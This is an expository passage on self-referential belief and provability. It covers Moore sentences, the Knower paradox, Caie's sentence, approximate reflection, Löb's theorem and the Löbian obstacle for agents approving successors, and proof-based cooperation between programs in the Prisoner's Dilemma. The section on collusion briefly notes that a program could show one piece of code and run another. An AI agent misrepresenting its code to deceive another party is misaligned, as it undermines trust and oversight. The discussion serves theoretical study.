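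Any such rule needs a rough forecast of where the reasoning will lead. Vane can't make an exact forecast, because it would then already know the routine's answer and have no reason to run the routine. It has to estimate how often similar reasoning has changed its mind and how often those changes were right. Some experiments test how well language models can forecast the results of their own reasoning.

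## Claims about one's own credence that the credence makes true or false

Vane's forecast of where its reasoning about π will lead has no effect on π. But the truth of some claims depends on what the agent thinks of them. The mildest example is a version of the philosopher G. E. Moore's famous sentence: "It is raining, and I do not know that it is raining."

This can easily be true, for instance when rain is falling and Vane has no data. But Vane can't know it, because it would have to know both halves, and knowing the first makes the second false.

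The logician Frederic Fitch showed in 1963 that if every truth could be known, every truth would already be known. Suppose it is raining and nobody knows it. Then "it is raining and nobody knows it" is true, but nobody can know it, because anyone who did would know that it is raining, which would make the sentence false. So if any truth is unknown, there is also a truth that nobody can know.

### Where the self-refutation comes from

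In *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Yamada (2026) asks which other sentences behave like Moore's. Yamada calls a sentence unknowable if an agent can never believe it while it is true, and unbelievable if an agent can never believe it at all. Every unknowable sentence *φ* is equivalent to its own Moore sentence, "*φ*, and I do not believe *φ*".

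That result follows almost directly from the definition, since an unknowable sentence can be true only if the agent doesn't believe it. Yamada gives a more informative account of the conflict, in which an agent that truly believed an unknowable sentence would have to contradict something it already believes or considers possible. If "It is raining, and I do not believe it" is true, the agent considers it possible that it isn't raining, but believing the sentence means ruling that possibility out.

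An agent can falsely believe Moore's sentence, "it is raining, and I do not believe that it is raining", if it lacks positive introspection, meaning that it can believe something without believing that it believes it. Suppose there are two worlds, one wet and one dry, and in each of them Vane considers only the other possible. In the dry world, Vane believes that it is in the wet world, where it is raining and Vane believes that it is dry. Vane therefore believes Moore's sentence. Its beliefs are consistent, but the second half of the sentence is false because Vane does believe that it is raining. With positive introspection, Vane would also believe that it believes this, and its beliefs would contradict each other. For consistent agents with positive introspection, the unbelievable sentences and the unknowable ones are therefore the same.

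Joining two Moore sentences with "or" can remove the problem. Vane can believe "either it will rain and I don't believe it will, or it will snow and I don't believe it will" if Vane is sure that it will either rain or snow but not sure which.

Announcing a Moore sentence also makes it false. If someone tells Vane "it is raining, and you do not know it", Vane then knows that it is raining. When the agent's information divides the worlds into cells that don't overlap, the unknowable sentences are exactly those that become false after enough announcements. Yamada takes much of this equivalence from a 2010 paper by Holliday and Icard. (A related paradox about two agents' beliefs comes from diagonalisation instead, and a later section covers it.)

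### The Knower

Moore's sentence does no harm, because Vane can simply fail to know it. The diagonal lemma supplies a more troublesome sentence by removing the rain. Let N be a sentence for which arithmetic proves

N ↔ not K(N),

so that N is true exactly when the agent does not know it. David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed in 1960 that such a sentence makes some modest assumptions about knowledge inconsistent. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, trace the contradiction to two principles. Factivity means that whatever the agent knows is true. Necessitation means that if we can prove a sentence, the agent knows it. The contradiction takes six steps.

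1. Suppose the agent knows N.
2. By Factivity, N is true.
3. N is true only if the agent does not know it, so the agent does not know N, which contradicts step 1.
4. The supposition was therefore wrong, and the agent does not know N.
5. N is true exactly when the agent does not know it, so N is true.
6. We have now proved N, so by Necessitation the agent knows N, which contradicts step 4.

It isn't enough to call N an unknowable truth, as we did with Moore's sentence, because the first five steps prove N. Kaplan and Montague's own version replaces Necessitation with the weaker assumption that the agent knows some arithmetic, the instance of Factivity used in step 2, and the logical consequences of what it knows. An agent that misses some consequences could escape the paradox, but it would have to miss one in a proof of only five short steps.

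The logic of knowledge in the first section satisfies both Factivity and Necessitation without contradiction. In that logic, K is an operator that attaches to a sentence, and nothing in the language guarantees that a sentence like N exists. In the Knower, K is a predicate that applies to the code numbers of sentences, so N exists by the diagonal lemma.

Credences might seem to escape the Knower, because being certain of something does not make it true. Cieśliński and colleagues accordingly keep Necessitation for credence 1 and reject Factivity. However, Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, derives a contradiction about the right credence, R, from a much weaker principle:

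R(*q* and R(*q*) = 0) = 0.

This requires an agent to give zero credence to "*q*, and the right credence in *q* is zero", which closely resembles Moore's sentence. Of the two repairs to Rational Reflection discussed earlier, Trust implies this requirement directly, and New Reflection implies it at least when we can list the candidate credence functions.

Let L be a sentence equivalent to "R(L) = 0". Substituting L for *q* makes the two halves of the conjunction equivalent, so the principle gives R(L and L) = 0, and therefore R(L) = 0. That is equivalent to L, so we have proved L, but the right credence in a proved sentence should not be zero.

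This argument uses neither reductio nor reasoning by cases, so philosophers who treat the Liar paradox ("this sentence is not true") by restricting those forms of reasoning can't use the same treatment here. One response is to give up the principle, but it is already such a weak ban on akrasia that giving it up would leave little hope of finding a better one. Another is to deny that L has a right credence. This seems to give up less, though it means accepting that some apparently meaningful sentences have no right credence.

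### Caie's sentence

The sentence D from the first section is true exactly when Vane's credence in D is below one half. Michael Caie argued in 2013 that rationality can require an agent to violate the probability rules for sentences like D.

People could face such claims even when no one has used arithmetic to construct them. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts an example from Hilary Greaves in which Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if her credence that he will promote her is below one half. Alice cannot fake a lack of confidence, and the puzzle is what her credence should be.

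Suppose Vane is coherent, knows its own credences, and knows that D is true exactly when its credence in D is below one half. If its credence in D is at least one half, Vane is certain that D is false, so its credence should be 0. If its credence is below one half, Vane is certain that D is true, so its credence should be 1. Vane therefore cannot be both coherent and perfectly introspective, whatever its credence in D.

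The philosophers Andy Egan and Adam Elga concluded in 2005 that someone in Alice's position should not believe that the promotion works this way, because a rational agent should never think that its considered opinions are reliably wrong. That answer might work for Alice, but Campbell-Moore points out that it doesn't help with D, because we can prove by arithmetic how D works.

D has no fixed point because of its sharp threshold at one half. Two similar cases lack that threshold and do have fixed points. In Greaves's original example, Alice's chance of promotion is 1 − *x* when her credence is *x*, so a credence of 0.5 matches the chance. *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen, 2021) also describes a man whose chance of jumping across a chasm equals his confidence that he will make it. Any credence he has matches the chance, although only 0 and 1 match the outcome.

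Caie's second argument uses accuracy. We can score Vane's credences in D and its negation by adding their squared errors, as Brier's original score does.

| Credence in D | Credence in not-D | Truth value of D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | True | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | True | 1.125 |
| 0.49 | 0 | True | 0.2601 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | False | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 1 | False | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | False | 2 |

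Let *x* be an agent's credence in D, which is true exactly when *x* is below one half. If *x* is at least one half, the squared error is *x*², which is smallest at *x* = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. If *x* is below one half, the squared error is (1 − *x*)², which is always more than 0.25. A coherent agent has the same squared error on the negation of D, so its lowest possible total is 0.50, with a credence of 0.5 in each. An incoherent agent can reduce the total to 0.25 with a credence of 0.5 in D and 1 in its negation, which is then true.

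The Brier score usually supports coherence, because for every incoherent pair there is a coherent one with a lower, and so better, score whatever happens. The pair (0.25, 0.75) seems to beat (0.5, 1) because it scores 0.125 instead of 0.25 if D is false, and 1.125 instead of 1.25 if D is true. But if Vane adopted (0.25, 0.75), D would be true, so Vane would score 1.125. Caie thinks Vane should compare only the scores it would actually get.

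### Rejecting the scoring argument

Campbell-Moore accepts these calculations but shows that Caie's rule has other strange results. D and "D and D" are logically equivalent, but the rule requires credence 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second. For a sentence that is true exactly when Vane's credence in it lies between −0.25 and 0.5, a credence of −0.25 scores best. We can still require credences to lie between 0 and 1, but under Caie's rule we can no longer justify that requirement by appealing to accuracy.

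The rule also conflicts with introspection. If a sentence is true exactly when Vane's credence in it is at most one half, the best score comes from a credence of exactly one half. That credence makes the sentence true, but Vane is then only half confident that its credence is at most one half. This weakens Caie's overall case, since his first argument against coherence was that coherence conflicts with introspection.

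The philosophers Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein argue that Caie's rule is wrong because it rewards an agent for making the world fit its credences, when credences are supposed to fit the world. A forecaster who seeds clouds to make his rain forecast come true improves his score in much the same way. On their view, Vane should judge credences by how accurate they look to it now, and ignore how accurate they would become if it adopted them.

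This seems right, but it doesn't tell Vane what to believe about D. Suppose Vane's credences in D and its negation are 1/3 and 2/3. If Vane calculates expected scores in the usual way, these credences look best, as any coherent agent's do under a proper score. Campbell-Moore objects that this calculation ignores what Vane knows about itself. If someone were certain that a coin had landed tails and also certain that she was certain it had landed heads, her credences would look best by the same calculation. Since Vane knows that its credence in D is 1/3, it knows that D is true, so the most accurate credences are 1 and 0. Once Vane adopts those, D is false and the most accurate credences are 0 and 1. Adopting these makes D true again.

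Vane also loses money if it bets according to its credence in D, whatever precise value that credence has. If the credence is at least one half, D is false, and Vane will pay $50 or more for a ticket that is worth $100 only if D is true. If the credence is lower, D is true, and Vane will sell the same ticket for less than $50 and owe $100. Campbell-Moore suggests that agents should not bet according to their credences in such cases.

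### Suspending judgement

If no number works, perhaps Vane shouldn't have a single number as its credence in D. Bowen argues that Vane should suspend judgement about D, and represents this attitude by a set of credence functions instead of a single one. This differs from having a credence of 0.5, which means considering D exactly as likely as heads on a fair coin. An agent that suspends judgement may have no view about which is more likely.

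Campbell-Moore's work on imprecise credences suggests how a set of credence functions can be stable when none of its members is. Suppose Vane's set contains one function that gives D credence 0 and another that gives it credence 1. If the first were Vane's credence function, D would be true and Vane should move to 1. If the second were, D would be false and Vane should move to 0. Revising both members therefore swaps their credences in D and leaves the set unchanged.

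Another sentence defeats this solution. Let S be true exactly when at least one function in Vane's set gives S a credence below one half. If there is such a function, S is true, and a Vane that knows its own set should be certain of S, which means every function in the set should give S credence 1. But if every function does, S is false. Philosophers call this a revenge problem, because the solution's own concepts produce a new paradox.

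Bowen expects a revenge problem and replies that Vane's attitude to sentences like S should be indeterminate, meaning that there is no fact about which set of functions is Vane's. A set of sets of functions can represent this. We can then write a new sentence about indeterminate attitudes, Bowen can respond with a further level of indeterminacy, and so on. The reply may be plausible for people, whose attitudes are often vague, but it is less plausible for a program that stores its set of functions in memory, because the contents of its memory are definite.

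### Languages with and without self-reference

We could also use a language in which D can't be stated. Alfred Tarski responded to the Liar by dividing language into levels, and a typed language does the same for probability. Sentences at level 0 don't mention credences, sentences at level 1 can mention credences in level 0 sentences, and so on. D mentions the credence in D, so it would have to be one level above itself, and no sentence in the typed language can be.

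This makes some ordinary claims impossible to state. Suppose Vane has a credence about whether all of Squall's credences are well calibrated, and Squall has one about whether all of Vane's are. Each claim would have to be at a higher level than the other.

Operator languages, like the one with K in the first section, avoid levels. They can express "Vane is certain that Squall's credence in rain is 0.5". But Campbell-Moore notes that they can't easily generalise over sentences, as in "Squall has some credence that is neither 0 nor 1". They also don't prevent all trouble, because they can describe Alice's promotion if we just add the boss's rule as an assumption.

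Sometimes a sentence refers to itself only because of facts about the world. Suppose a candidate for prime minister says, "I don't have high credence in anything that the next prime minister says today", and then wins. No rule of grammar could have identified the self-reference, because it depends on the election. This is a strong reason to allow such sentences in the language and then work out how to handle them.

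### Kripke-style and revision semantics

A semantics specifies which sentences are true. Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth does this in stages, and Campbell-Moore adapts it to probability. First we settle the sentences that don't mention credence, then those about credences in the settled ones, and so on until no more sentences can be settled. D is never settled, so its probability is a range from 0 to 1.

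In the basic version, "D or not D" doesn't settle either, so it doesn't get probability 1, even though the usual rules require it to. In a variant, a sentence settles if it is true under every acceptable way of assigning truth values to the unsettled sentences. This makes "D or not D" certain and leads to the sets of credence functions described above.

The Kripke-style approach also allows a form of introspection. Campbell-Moore restates the introspection principle so that if it is *true* that Vane's credence in a claim is at least *r*, Vane is certain that her credence is at least *r*. Neither "Vane's credence in D is at least one half" nor its denial counts as true, so the principle does not apply to D.

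Revision semantics keeps classical logic and ordinary probabilities but doesn't require credences to settle on final values. It starts with any assignment of credences, works out which sentences that assignment makes true, revises the credences to match, and repeats. Vane's credence, which switches endlessly between 0 and 1, is a simple example.

A gentler version, which extends work by Hannes Leitgeb, sets the probability of a sentence to the fraction of stages so far at which it was true. If D is true at the first stage, its probability runs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, 1/2, and approaches one half. The probabilities of other sentences never converge. For example, one sentence becomes true when its probability falls to 0.4, becomes false when it rises to 0.6, and otherwise keeps its previous truth value. Its probability swings between 0.4 and 0.6 forever. The theory continues past the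 finite stages, where it can assign this sentence infinitely many different values, and nothing determines which is correct.

### Type-free axioms

Cieśliński and colleagues start from axioms instead of building a semantics. Their basic system has one probability predicate, which applies to every sentence, including sentences that contain the predicate itself. The system uses classical logic, the usual rules for adding probabilities, and Necessitation. Sentences of pure mathematics get probability 1 exactly when they are true.

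The system is consistent, but it becomes inconsistent if we add the introspection axiom that whenever the agent is certain of a claim, it is certain that it is certain. Let M be a sentence that is true exactly when the agent is not certain of M. If the agent were certain of M, the new axiom would make it certain that it is certain of M, and therefore certain that M is false. A coherent agent can't be certain of both M and its negation, so it isn't certain of M, and M is true. But this proves M, so by Necessitation the agent is certain of M, which is a contradiction.

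The contradiction depends on treating introspection as an axiom, which makes the agent certain of whatever follows from it. The proof does not rule out that an agent could always be certain of its certainties without being certain that it always is. M would then be true, and the agent's credence in M would be below 1.

### Approximate reflection

Paul Christiano and colleagues, in a paper from a computer science background that Campbell-Moore discusses, keep ordinary probabilities and weaken introspection instead. Their reflection schema applies to every sentence *q* and all rational numbers *a* and *b*:

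if *a* < C(*q*) < *b*, then C("*a* < C(*q*) < *b*") = 1.

An agent that satisfies it is certain what its credences are to any finite precision, but may be uncertain of their exact values.

The agent must then have credence exactly 0.5 in D, the claim that its credence in D is below 0.5. If its credence were 0.4, the agent would be certain that its credence was between 0.3 and 0.5, and so certain of D. If its credence were 0.6, the agent would be certain that D was false. At 0.5, the agent is certain that its credence is between 0.49 and 0.51, and between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but it assigns only 0.5 to the claim that its credence is below 0.5.

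We can use a fixed-point theorem to show that some coherent assignment of credences satisfies the schema for every sentence at once. For each assignment A, we collect the coherent assignments that are certain of every true claim of the form "*a* < C(*q*) < *b*" about A's credences. The collection is never empty, because we can read "C" as a name for A and give credence 1 to whatever is then true. Any mixture of two assignments in the collection also belongs to it. An assignment that belongs to its own collection satisfies the schema. Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to functions whose values are sets, guarantees that such an assignment exists if the collections vary without sudden jumps as A changes.

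The open intervals, which exclude their endpoints, prevent those jumps. Suppose a sequence of assignments approaches A. If A's credence in *q* is strictly between *a* and *b*, then so are the credences in *q* of all the assignments close enough to A. The members of their collections are therefore certain that the credence in *q* is strictly between *a* and *b*, and so is any assignment that those members approach.

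With closed intervals this could fail. A's credence in D might be exactly 0.5 while the credences approaching it were all slightly lower, so "C(D) is at least 0.5" would be true of A but false of every assignment in the series. The same jump prevented a fixed point in the first section, and a small imprecision about one's own credences removes it. That seems a small loss of precision for a program that stores its credences to a limited number of decimal places.

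### Whether a program could have such credences

Kakutani's theorem shows that the assignment exists but gives no way to calculate it. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that calculation is impossible for a much wider class of credences. They begin with two requirements that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for a formal theory of inductive reasoning. The theory's language should be rich enough for science, so it should at least include arithmetic, and the theory's probabilities should be accessible, ideally to a computer.

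Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's well-known 1982 framework meets the first requirement but fails the second badly. It assumes that every possible world contains exactly the ordinary natural numbers (a fixed domain) and that worlds differ only in empirical facts. Every arithmetical truth therefore holds in every world and has probability 1, and every arithmetical falsehood has probability 0.

Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of true sentences of arithmetic. If one could, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence that is true exactly when the formula does not hold of it. In Gaifman and Snir's framework, the true sentences are the ones with probability 1, so a formula that defined the probabilities would also let us define truth. The probabilities are therefore undefinable in arithmetic. This is much worse than being uncomputable, because limit-computable quantities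 are definable in arithmetic even when they are uncomputable.

Gaifman and Snir's solution was to require definitions only for the probabilities of simple empirical sentences, which contain no quantifiers such as "every" or "some". Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up most of what the language of arithmetic was meant to express.

Dropping the fixed domain isn't enough either if we keep a rule called the Gaifman condition. Under this rule, the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as *n* grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers from 0 to *n* has it. The rule follows from a fixed domain, but we can also impose it without one.

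Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, arithmetic can prove each case, so the probability of a counterexample among the first *n* numbers is 0 for every *n*, and by the Gaifman condition the conjecture has probability 1. If it is false, arithmetic can prove that some particular number is a counterexample, so the conjecture has probability 0. Either way, the probability matches the truth, although nobody has a proof. Repeating the argument for sentences with more quantifiers shows that the probability matches the truth for every sentence of arithmetic, so Tarski's theorem applies again.

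The credences described by Christiano and colleagues violate the Gaifman condition, as D shows. The agent gives credence 0.5 to "my credence in D is below one half", which is equivalent to "for some *n*, my credence in D is below one half by more than 1/*n*". But for each particular *n*, the agent is certain that its credence in D is not below one half by more than 1/*n*. Its credence that the claim holds for some *n* up to *N* is therefore 0 however large *N* is, whereas the Gaifman condition requires that credence to approach 0.5 as *N* grows.

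Mercier and colleagues therefore drop both assumptions. They require only that theorems have probability 1 and that, when arithmetic proves two claims can't both be true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities. Limit-computable probabilities can satisfy these weaker rules. One construction goes through all the sentences in order and adds each one to the axioms, unless the axioms and the sentences added so far refute it, in which case it adds the negation. Everything in the resulting theory gets probability 1, and everything else gets 0. A program can approximate this by assuming that there is no refutation until it finds one. Mixing theories built from different empirical starting points gives probabilities between 0 and 1, which an agent can update on evidence.

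However, no program can compute such probabilities to any desired precision. If one could, it could go through all the sentences of arithmetic, keeping either each sentence or its negation so that everything kept so far had a positive joint probability. At least one choice always works, and with enough precision the program could find it. Since contradictions have probability 0, the program would decide every sentence of arithmetic without contradicting itself or the axioms, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

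No program can approach every probability even from one side. If a program could approach them all from below, it could also approach them all from above, because the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1, and it could then compute every probability.

Mercier and colleagues consider limit-computable probabilities useless in practice, because when a program stops after a finite time, there is no way to know how close its output is to the limit. Many statistical methods also guarantee the right answer only in the limit, but statisticians usually know how fast those methods converge. As one solution, Mercier and colleagues suggest dropping the requirement that all theorems have probability 1. An agent might instead have to be certain of B only once it has learned both A and "if A, then B". Logical inductors, which a later section covers, are computable at every step because they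 satisfy the probability rules only in the limit. Their credences in sentences like D approach the threshold.

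## What Löb's theorem lets an agent prove about itself and about a copy

The Knower paradox relied on two principles: whatever the agent knows is true, and the agent knows whatever we can prove. If we read "knows" as "can prove", the contradiction disappears, because a consistent theory of arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. Löb's theorem describes exactly how much of that claim the theory can prove. This result limits how far an agent that relies on proofs can trust itself, but it also lets the agent cooperate with a copy of itself.

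### The theorem and its proof

Let T be Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, or any theory that extends it with a computable list of axioms. Proofs have code numbers, so T can express the claim that some number codes a proof of P in T. Logicians write this claim as □P. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The proof uses three facts. First, if T proves a claim, T also proves that the claim is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. Second, T proves this first fact about itself, that if a claim is provable, then its provability is also provable. Third, T proves that if "A implies B" and A are both provable, then B is provable.

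1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence X that T proves equivalent to "if X is provable, then P".
2. Working inside T, suppose that X is provable.
3. Then it is also provable that X is provable.
4. Since X is provable, so is "if X is provable, then P". Together with step 3, this makes P provable.
5. By the theorem's assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So P is true.
6. Steps 2 to 5 prove "if X is provable, then P", which is equivalent to X. So T proves X.
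7. T therefore also proves that X is provable.
8. From steps 6 and 7, T proves P.

Only step 5 uses the assumption □P → P, which can lead T to prove something false. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this danger with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. Suppose the hypothesis is false, and T proves that if it is provable, it is true. Then T proves the hypothesis, even though it is false.

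If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P means that T is consistent, i.e. that it never proves 0 = 1. So a theory that proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, presents as a special case of Löb's.

### Trusting a successor

Suppose Vane also operates a floodgate, and moves it only after proving in T that the move is safe. Its designers offer to replace it with a faster program that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Vane can prove that the successor will make only moves that T proves safe. To conclude that those moves will be safe, Vane also needs the claim that if T proves a move safe, then it is safe, even for moves Vane hasn't examined. But if T proved this claim for every move, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every move is safe, including the dangerous ones. Vane therefore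 can't approve the successor on these grounds, although the two programs are equally reliable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. They were studying "tiling" agents, which approve successors similar to themselves. The obstacle also applies if Vane keeps its code and just wants to rely on what it will prove tomorrow. Reflection requires an agent to defer to its future credences, but an agent that accepts only proofs can't adopt a general policy of deferring to its future proofs.

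Checking every move in advance would avoid the obstacle, but a better successor is meant to find moves that Vane can't. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, addresses this case, in which an agent must reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent.

One way to avoid this problem is to give Vane a stronger theory than its successor. Call the original theory T₀. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every sentence P, and let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁. If Vane uses T₂, it can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The program that uses T₀ can't approve anything further in this way. Starting with T₁₀₀ allows a hundred replacements instead of two, but each successor still uses a weaker theory than the one before. The later programs might be faster, but they couldn't prove some claims that their predecessors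 could. For example, T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, which T₀ can't prove if it is consistent.

An endless chain of theories, each of which trusts the next, leads to the procrastination paradox. Suppose a series of programs, one for each day, has to press a button on some day, and each program presses it unless it can prove that a later one will. Today's program reasons that tomorrow's will either press the button or have a proof that a later program will. Because it trusts tomorrow's proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed after today, and it waits. Every later program does the same, so none of them ever presses the button, and every program has proved something false. In the logical model of *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, naive approaches lead either to this paradox or to the Löbian obstacle.

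Vane could also ask its successor for a proof with each move. Löb's theorem is no obstacle here, because once Vane has checked a proof in T that a move is safe, Vane has itself proved that the move is safe. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, similarly proposes that when a program modifies itself, every modification must come with a proof. The drawback is that the old checker has to stay in place. If the successor wants to replace it with one that accepts proofs in the same theory, Vane again needs to trust proofs it hasn't seen.

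Agents could instead stop requiring proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility. The next section covers a theory in which an agent can trust its future credences.

### Two programs that read each other's code

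Löb's theorem becomes useful when a proof can make its own conclusion true. That doesn't happen in the successor problem, where the safety of a move depends on the floodgate and not on whether anyone has proved the move safe.

Suppose Vane and Squall play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect. In the version that Moshe Tennenholtz studied in 2004, the players are programs that read each other's code before they move. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can cooperate safely, but it will defect against a program that differs from it by a single comment.

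FairBot, which is less strict, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Mihály Bárász and colleagues proved in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that two FairBots cooperate with each other. It may seem that they should defect, since each needs a proof about the other before it cooperates. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them either gave the wrong answer or gave an invalid argument for the right one. The derivation in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) takes only a few lines. Let P be the claim that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

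1. Suppose that T proves P.
2. Each FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Because the opponent is also FairBot, this is a proof of P, and by step 1 there is one to find.
3. Each FairBot finds a proof and cooperates, so P is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only FairBot's code and basic facts about proofs, so T can carry them out. T therefore proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves P.
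6. A proof of P therefore exists, so each FairBot finds one and cooperates.

Neither FairBot has to move first, because the proof in step 5 doesn't start from either program's decision. FairBot also can't be exploited if T proves only true statements. T then can't prove that an opponent that defects will cooperate, so FairBot defects too.

Critch argues that no program can gain by defecting while FairBot cooperates, even if the two run in separate rooms and neither move affects the other. A program that searched for a proof as FairBot does, but defected after finding one, would have different code, and FairBot would find no proof that it cooperates.

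An agent can't simply run its opponent's code instead of looking for a proof. If Vane runs Squall to see what it will do, and Squall's first step is to run Vane, then the simulated Vane has to run another Squall, and so on, so no copy ever reaches a decision. A proof avoids this because it can establish what a search will find without performing the search.

Levine explains that simulation can work if there is some chance of stopping. Suppose each program cooperates immediately with probability 0.05, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. The chain of simulations will be 20 programs long on average. The last program cooperates, so all the others do too. Against a program that always defects, this program will still cooperate 5% of the time. The defector would earn an average of 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10, less than the 2 it could earn by cooperating.

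### Proofs of limited length

No computer can run FairBot as described, because it defects only after establishing that no proof of any length exists. A practical version, FairBot_k, checks all proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. Löb's original theorem doesn't cover this version, because a proof may exist but be longer than *k* characters.

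Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem applies to proofs of limited length. Let *p*(*k*) be a claim about the number *k*, and suppose T proves that, for every *k*, if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. If *f* grows fast enough, T also proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. For FairBot_k, *p*(*k*) is the claim that it cooperates with itself, and *f*(*k*) is *k*.

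The proof follows the same steps as before but also tracks the length of each proof involved. The general argument has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular *k* mainly requires writing *k* down. In binary, that takes 20 digits for a million and 40 for a trillion, so the limit grows much faster than the length of the argument. Step 3 of Löb's proof, which turns a proof of X into a proof that X is provable, is the hardest to bound because the new proof is longer and must still fit within the limit.

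Critch extends the result to programs with different code. Two such programs will cooperate if each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, their limits are high enough, and each allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code. Vane and Squall could therefore cooperate even if different teams wrote them in different languages.

The theorem doesn't give a usable value for the threshold, and Levine lists finding one as an open problem. Checking every possible proof is also impractical, because even two symbols can form about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 characters. Researchers know how these programs would behave from proofs, not from running them.

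### What the formalisation establishes

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked such proofs with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. Lean's check establishes that the theorems follow from the definitions, whoever wrote the proofs, but people still have to judge whether the ten basic definitions describe the intended games.

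Critch had assumed that step 3 lengthens a proof only modestly. For one specific proof system, Duclaux and colleagues prove that the new length is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the old one. This bound is enough for the theorem because the proofs in question are so short compared with *k*, but it is loose. Even if the original proof had only log₂ *k* characters, (log₂ *k*)¹⁶ would stay above *k* until *k* passed 10³², though the true threshold could be far lower.

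They also study CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. These are the outcomes when the limits are high enough.

| Opponent | FairBot_k | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| **Always defects** | Both defect | Both defect |
| **FairBot_k** | Both cooperate | CupodBot cooperates, FairBot_k defects |
| **CupodBot** | FairBot_k defects, CupodBot cooperates | Both defect |

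Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems friendlier than FairBot_k. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so Löb's theorem applies as it does to FairBot. The result is cooperation or defection, depending on which one the programs are written to carry out when they find a proof of it.

In this proof system, FairBot_k defects against CupodBot and CupodBot cooperates, which answers a question that Critch, Dennis and Russell left open in 2022. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot_k's code turns it into CupodBot. The same exchange turns any proof in the system into another proof of equal length, so the two programs' searches succeed or fail together and the programs must make opposite moves. FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. The argument depends on the system being designed to treat the two actions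 symmetrically. A system in which one action takes more symbols to write would need a different argument.

A program called DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". With a high enough limit, it defects against everyone, which corrects the 2022 paper's claim that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. In logic, an "if" claim is true whenever its first half is false. If DIMCID finds a proof of the claim, it defects, so "I cooperate" is false and the claim is true, whatever the opponent does. The bounded theorem then implies that such a proof exists. An agent that evaluates its options this way can therefore defect against a harmless opponent.

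The formalisation covers 78 pairings of twelve programs and decides 69 of them. In one of the nine open cases, FairBot_k plays a program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent is an exact copy of CupodBot. FairBot_k is not a copy, so the other program's search fails and it cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot_k must prove, in at most *k* characters, that a search through proofs of up to *k* characters fails. If the theory contained a short contradiction, that search would succeed, because anything follows from a contradiction. So the required proof would also show, in about *k* characters, that the theory has no contradiction shorter than about *k*. Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove that it has no contradictions of any length. It can prove the bounded statement for any fixed *k*, but nobody knows whether it can do so in about *k* characters.

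### Exact code and all-or-nothing belief

All these results assume that each program sees the code its opponent will run. But Squall could show Vane a cooperative program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the advantage disappears if both players can always change their programs' moves without changing what their opponents observe. The only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are then those of the ordinary game, here mutual defection.

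They also tested partial information by giving each of eight programs probabilities for which opponent it faced. When programs required a probability of at least 0.8 that they faced a program they would cooperate with, full cooperation first became stable once a signal based on how similarly programs behave removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. Programs that required certainty needed to know exactly which program they faced. These figures depend on the eight programs chosen, so they don't predict how much information other agents would need. A later section covers agents that cooperate because they are similar, without reading each other's code.

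Even with the right code, FairBot_k either finds a proof or doesn't. Suppose Squall has cooperated in 10,000 previous games, but its code is so complicated that Vane can't prove anything about its next move. If Vane runs FairBot_k, it will defect, just as it would against a program that always defects. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence before any proof is available, and suggests using logical induction to provide it.

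## Logical induction: learning to predict one's own beliefs

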